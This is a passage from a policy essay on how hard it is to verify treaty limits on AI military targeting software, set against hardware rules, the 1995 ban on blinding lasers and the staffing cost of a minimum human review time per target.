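Inspectors can count nuclear missiles because they are large, slow to build and hard to hide from satellites. Limits on targeting software would be harder to verify because software is easy to hide and quick to change. If a treaty required a person to approve every target, inspectors could visit a headquarters and watch an officer do so, but the next day an engineer could change one setting so that the program approved its own suggestions, with no visible change in the room. Records of how long officers spent on each target would be better evidence, but they would also reveal what the headquarters staff knew about their enemies, and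 the staff could alter the records before an inspection.

Rules about hardware are easier to check. Investigators in Ukraine could tell from a missing antenna that nobody had been steering certain Russian drones. A treaty could require every attack drone to carry a link that lets an operator abort the attack, and wreckage would expose some violations. However, the link would prove only that someone could have intervened, and jamming could cut it.

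A ban can succeed without inspections if states do not much want the weapon. In 1995 members of the same Geneva convention banned lasers designed to blind people, without an inspection system. No army depended on such lasers, so governments gave up little. The United States, Ukraine and Russia already use AI targeting in combat. A government that gave it up would lose a tool it believes is effective and, if a rival cheated, face an enemy that still had it. Stronger evidence from combat makes both losses look larger. However, Washington and Moscow were blocking binding rules well before the Iran war, so this is still mainly an argument about incentives.

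How much military capability a country would lose also depends on which limit it accepts. The United States would lose a great deal if Maven were banned, but might lose surprisingly little if a person had to check each target for ten minutes. At the Iran campaign's average of 340 targets a day, the checks would take about 57 hours of work a day, or seven people on eight-hour shifts. The first day's 1,000 targets would have needed 21 people. A ten-minute delay hardly matters for a headquarters or a factory that has stood in the same place for years, but it could let a mobile launcher escape. A drone that has lost contact with its pilot could not comply at all. A minimum checking time for fixed targets would therefore be among the easiest limits for an army to accept, though inspectors would struggle to verify it.
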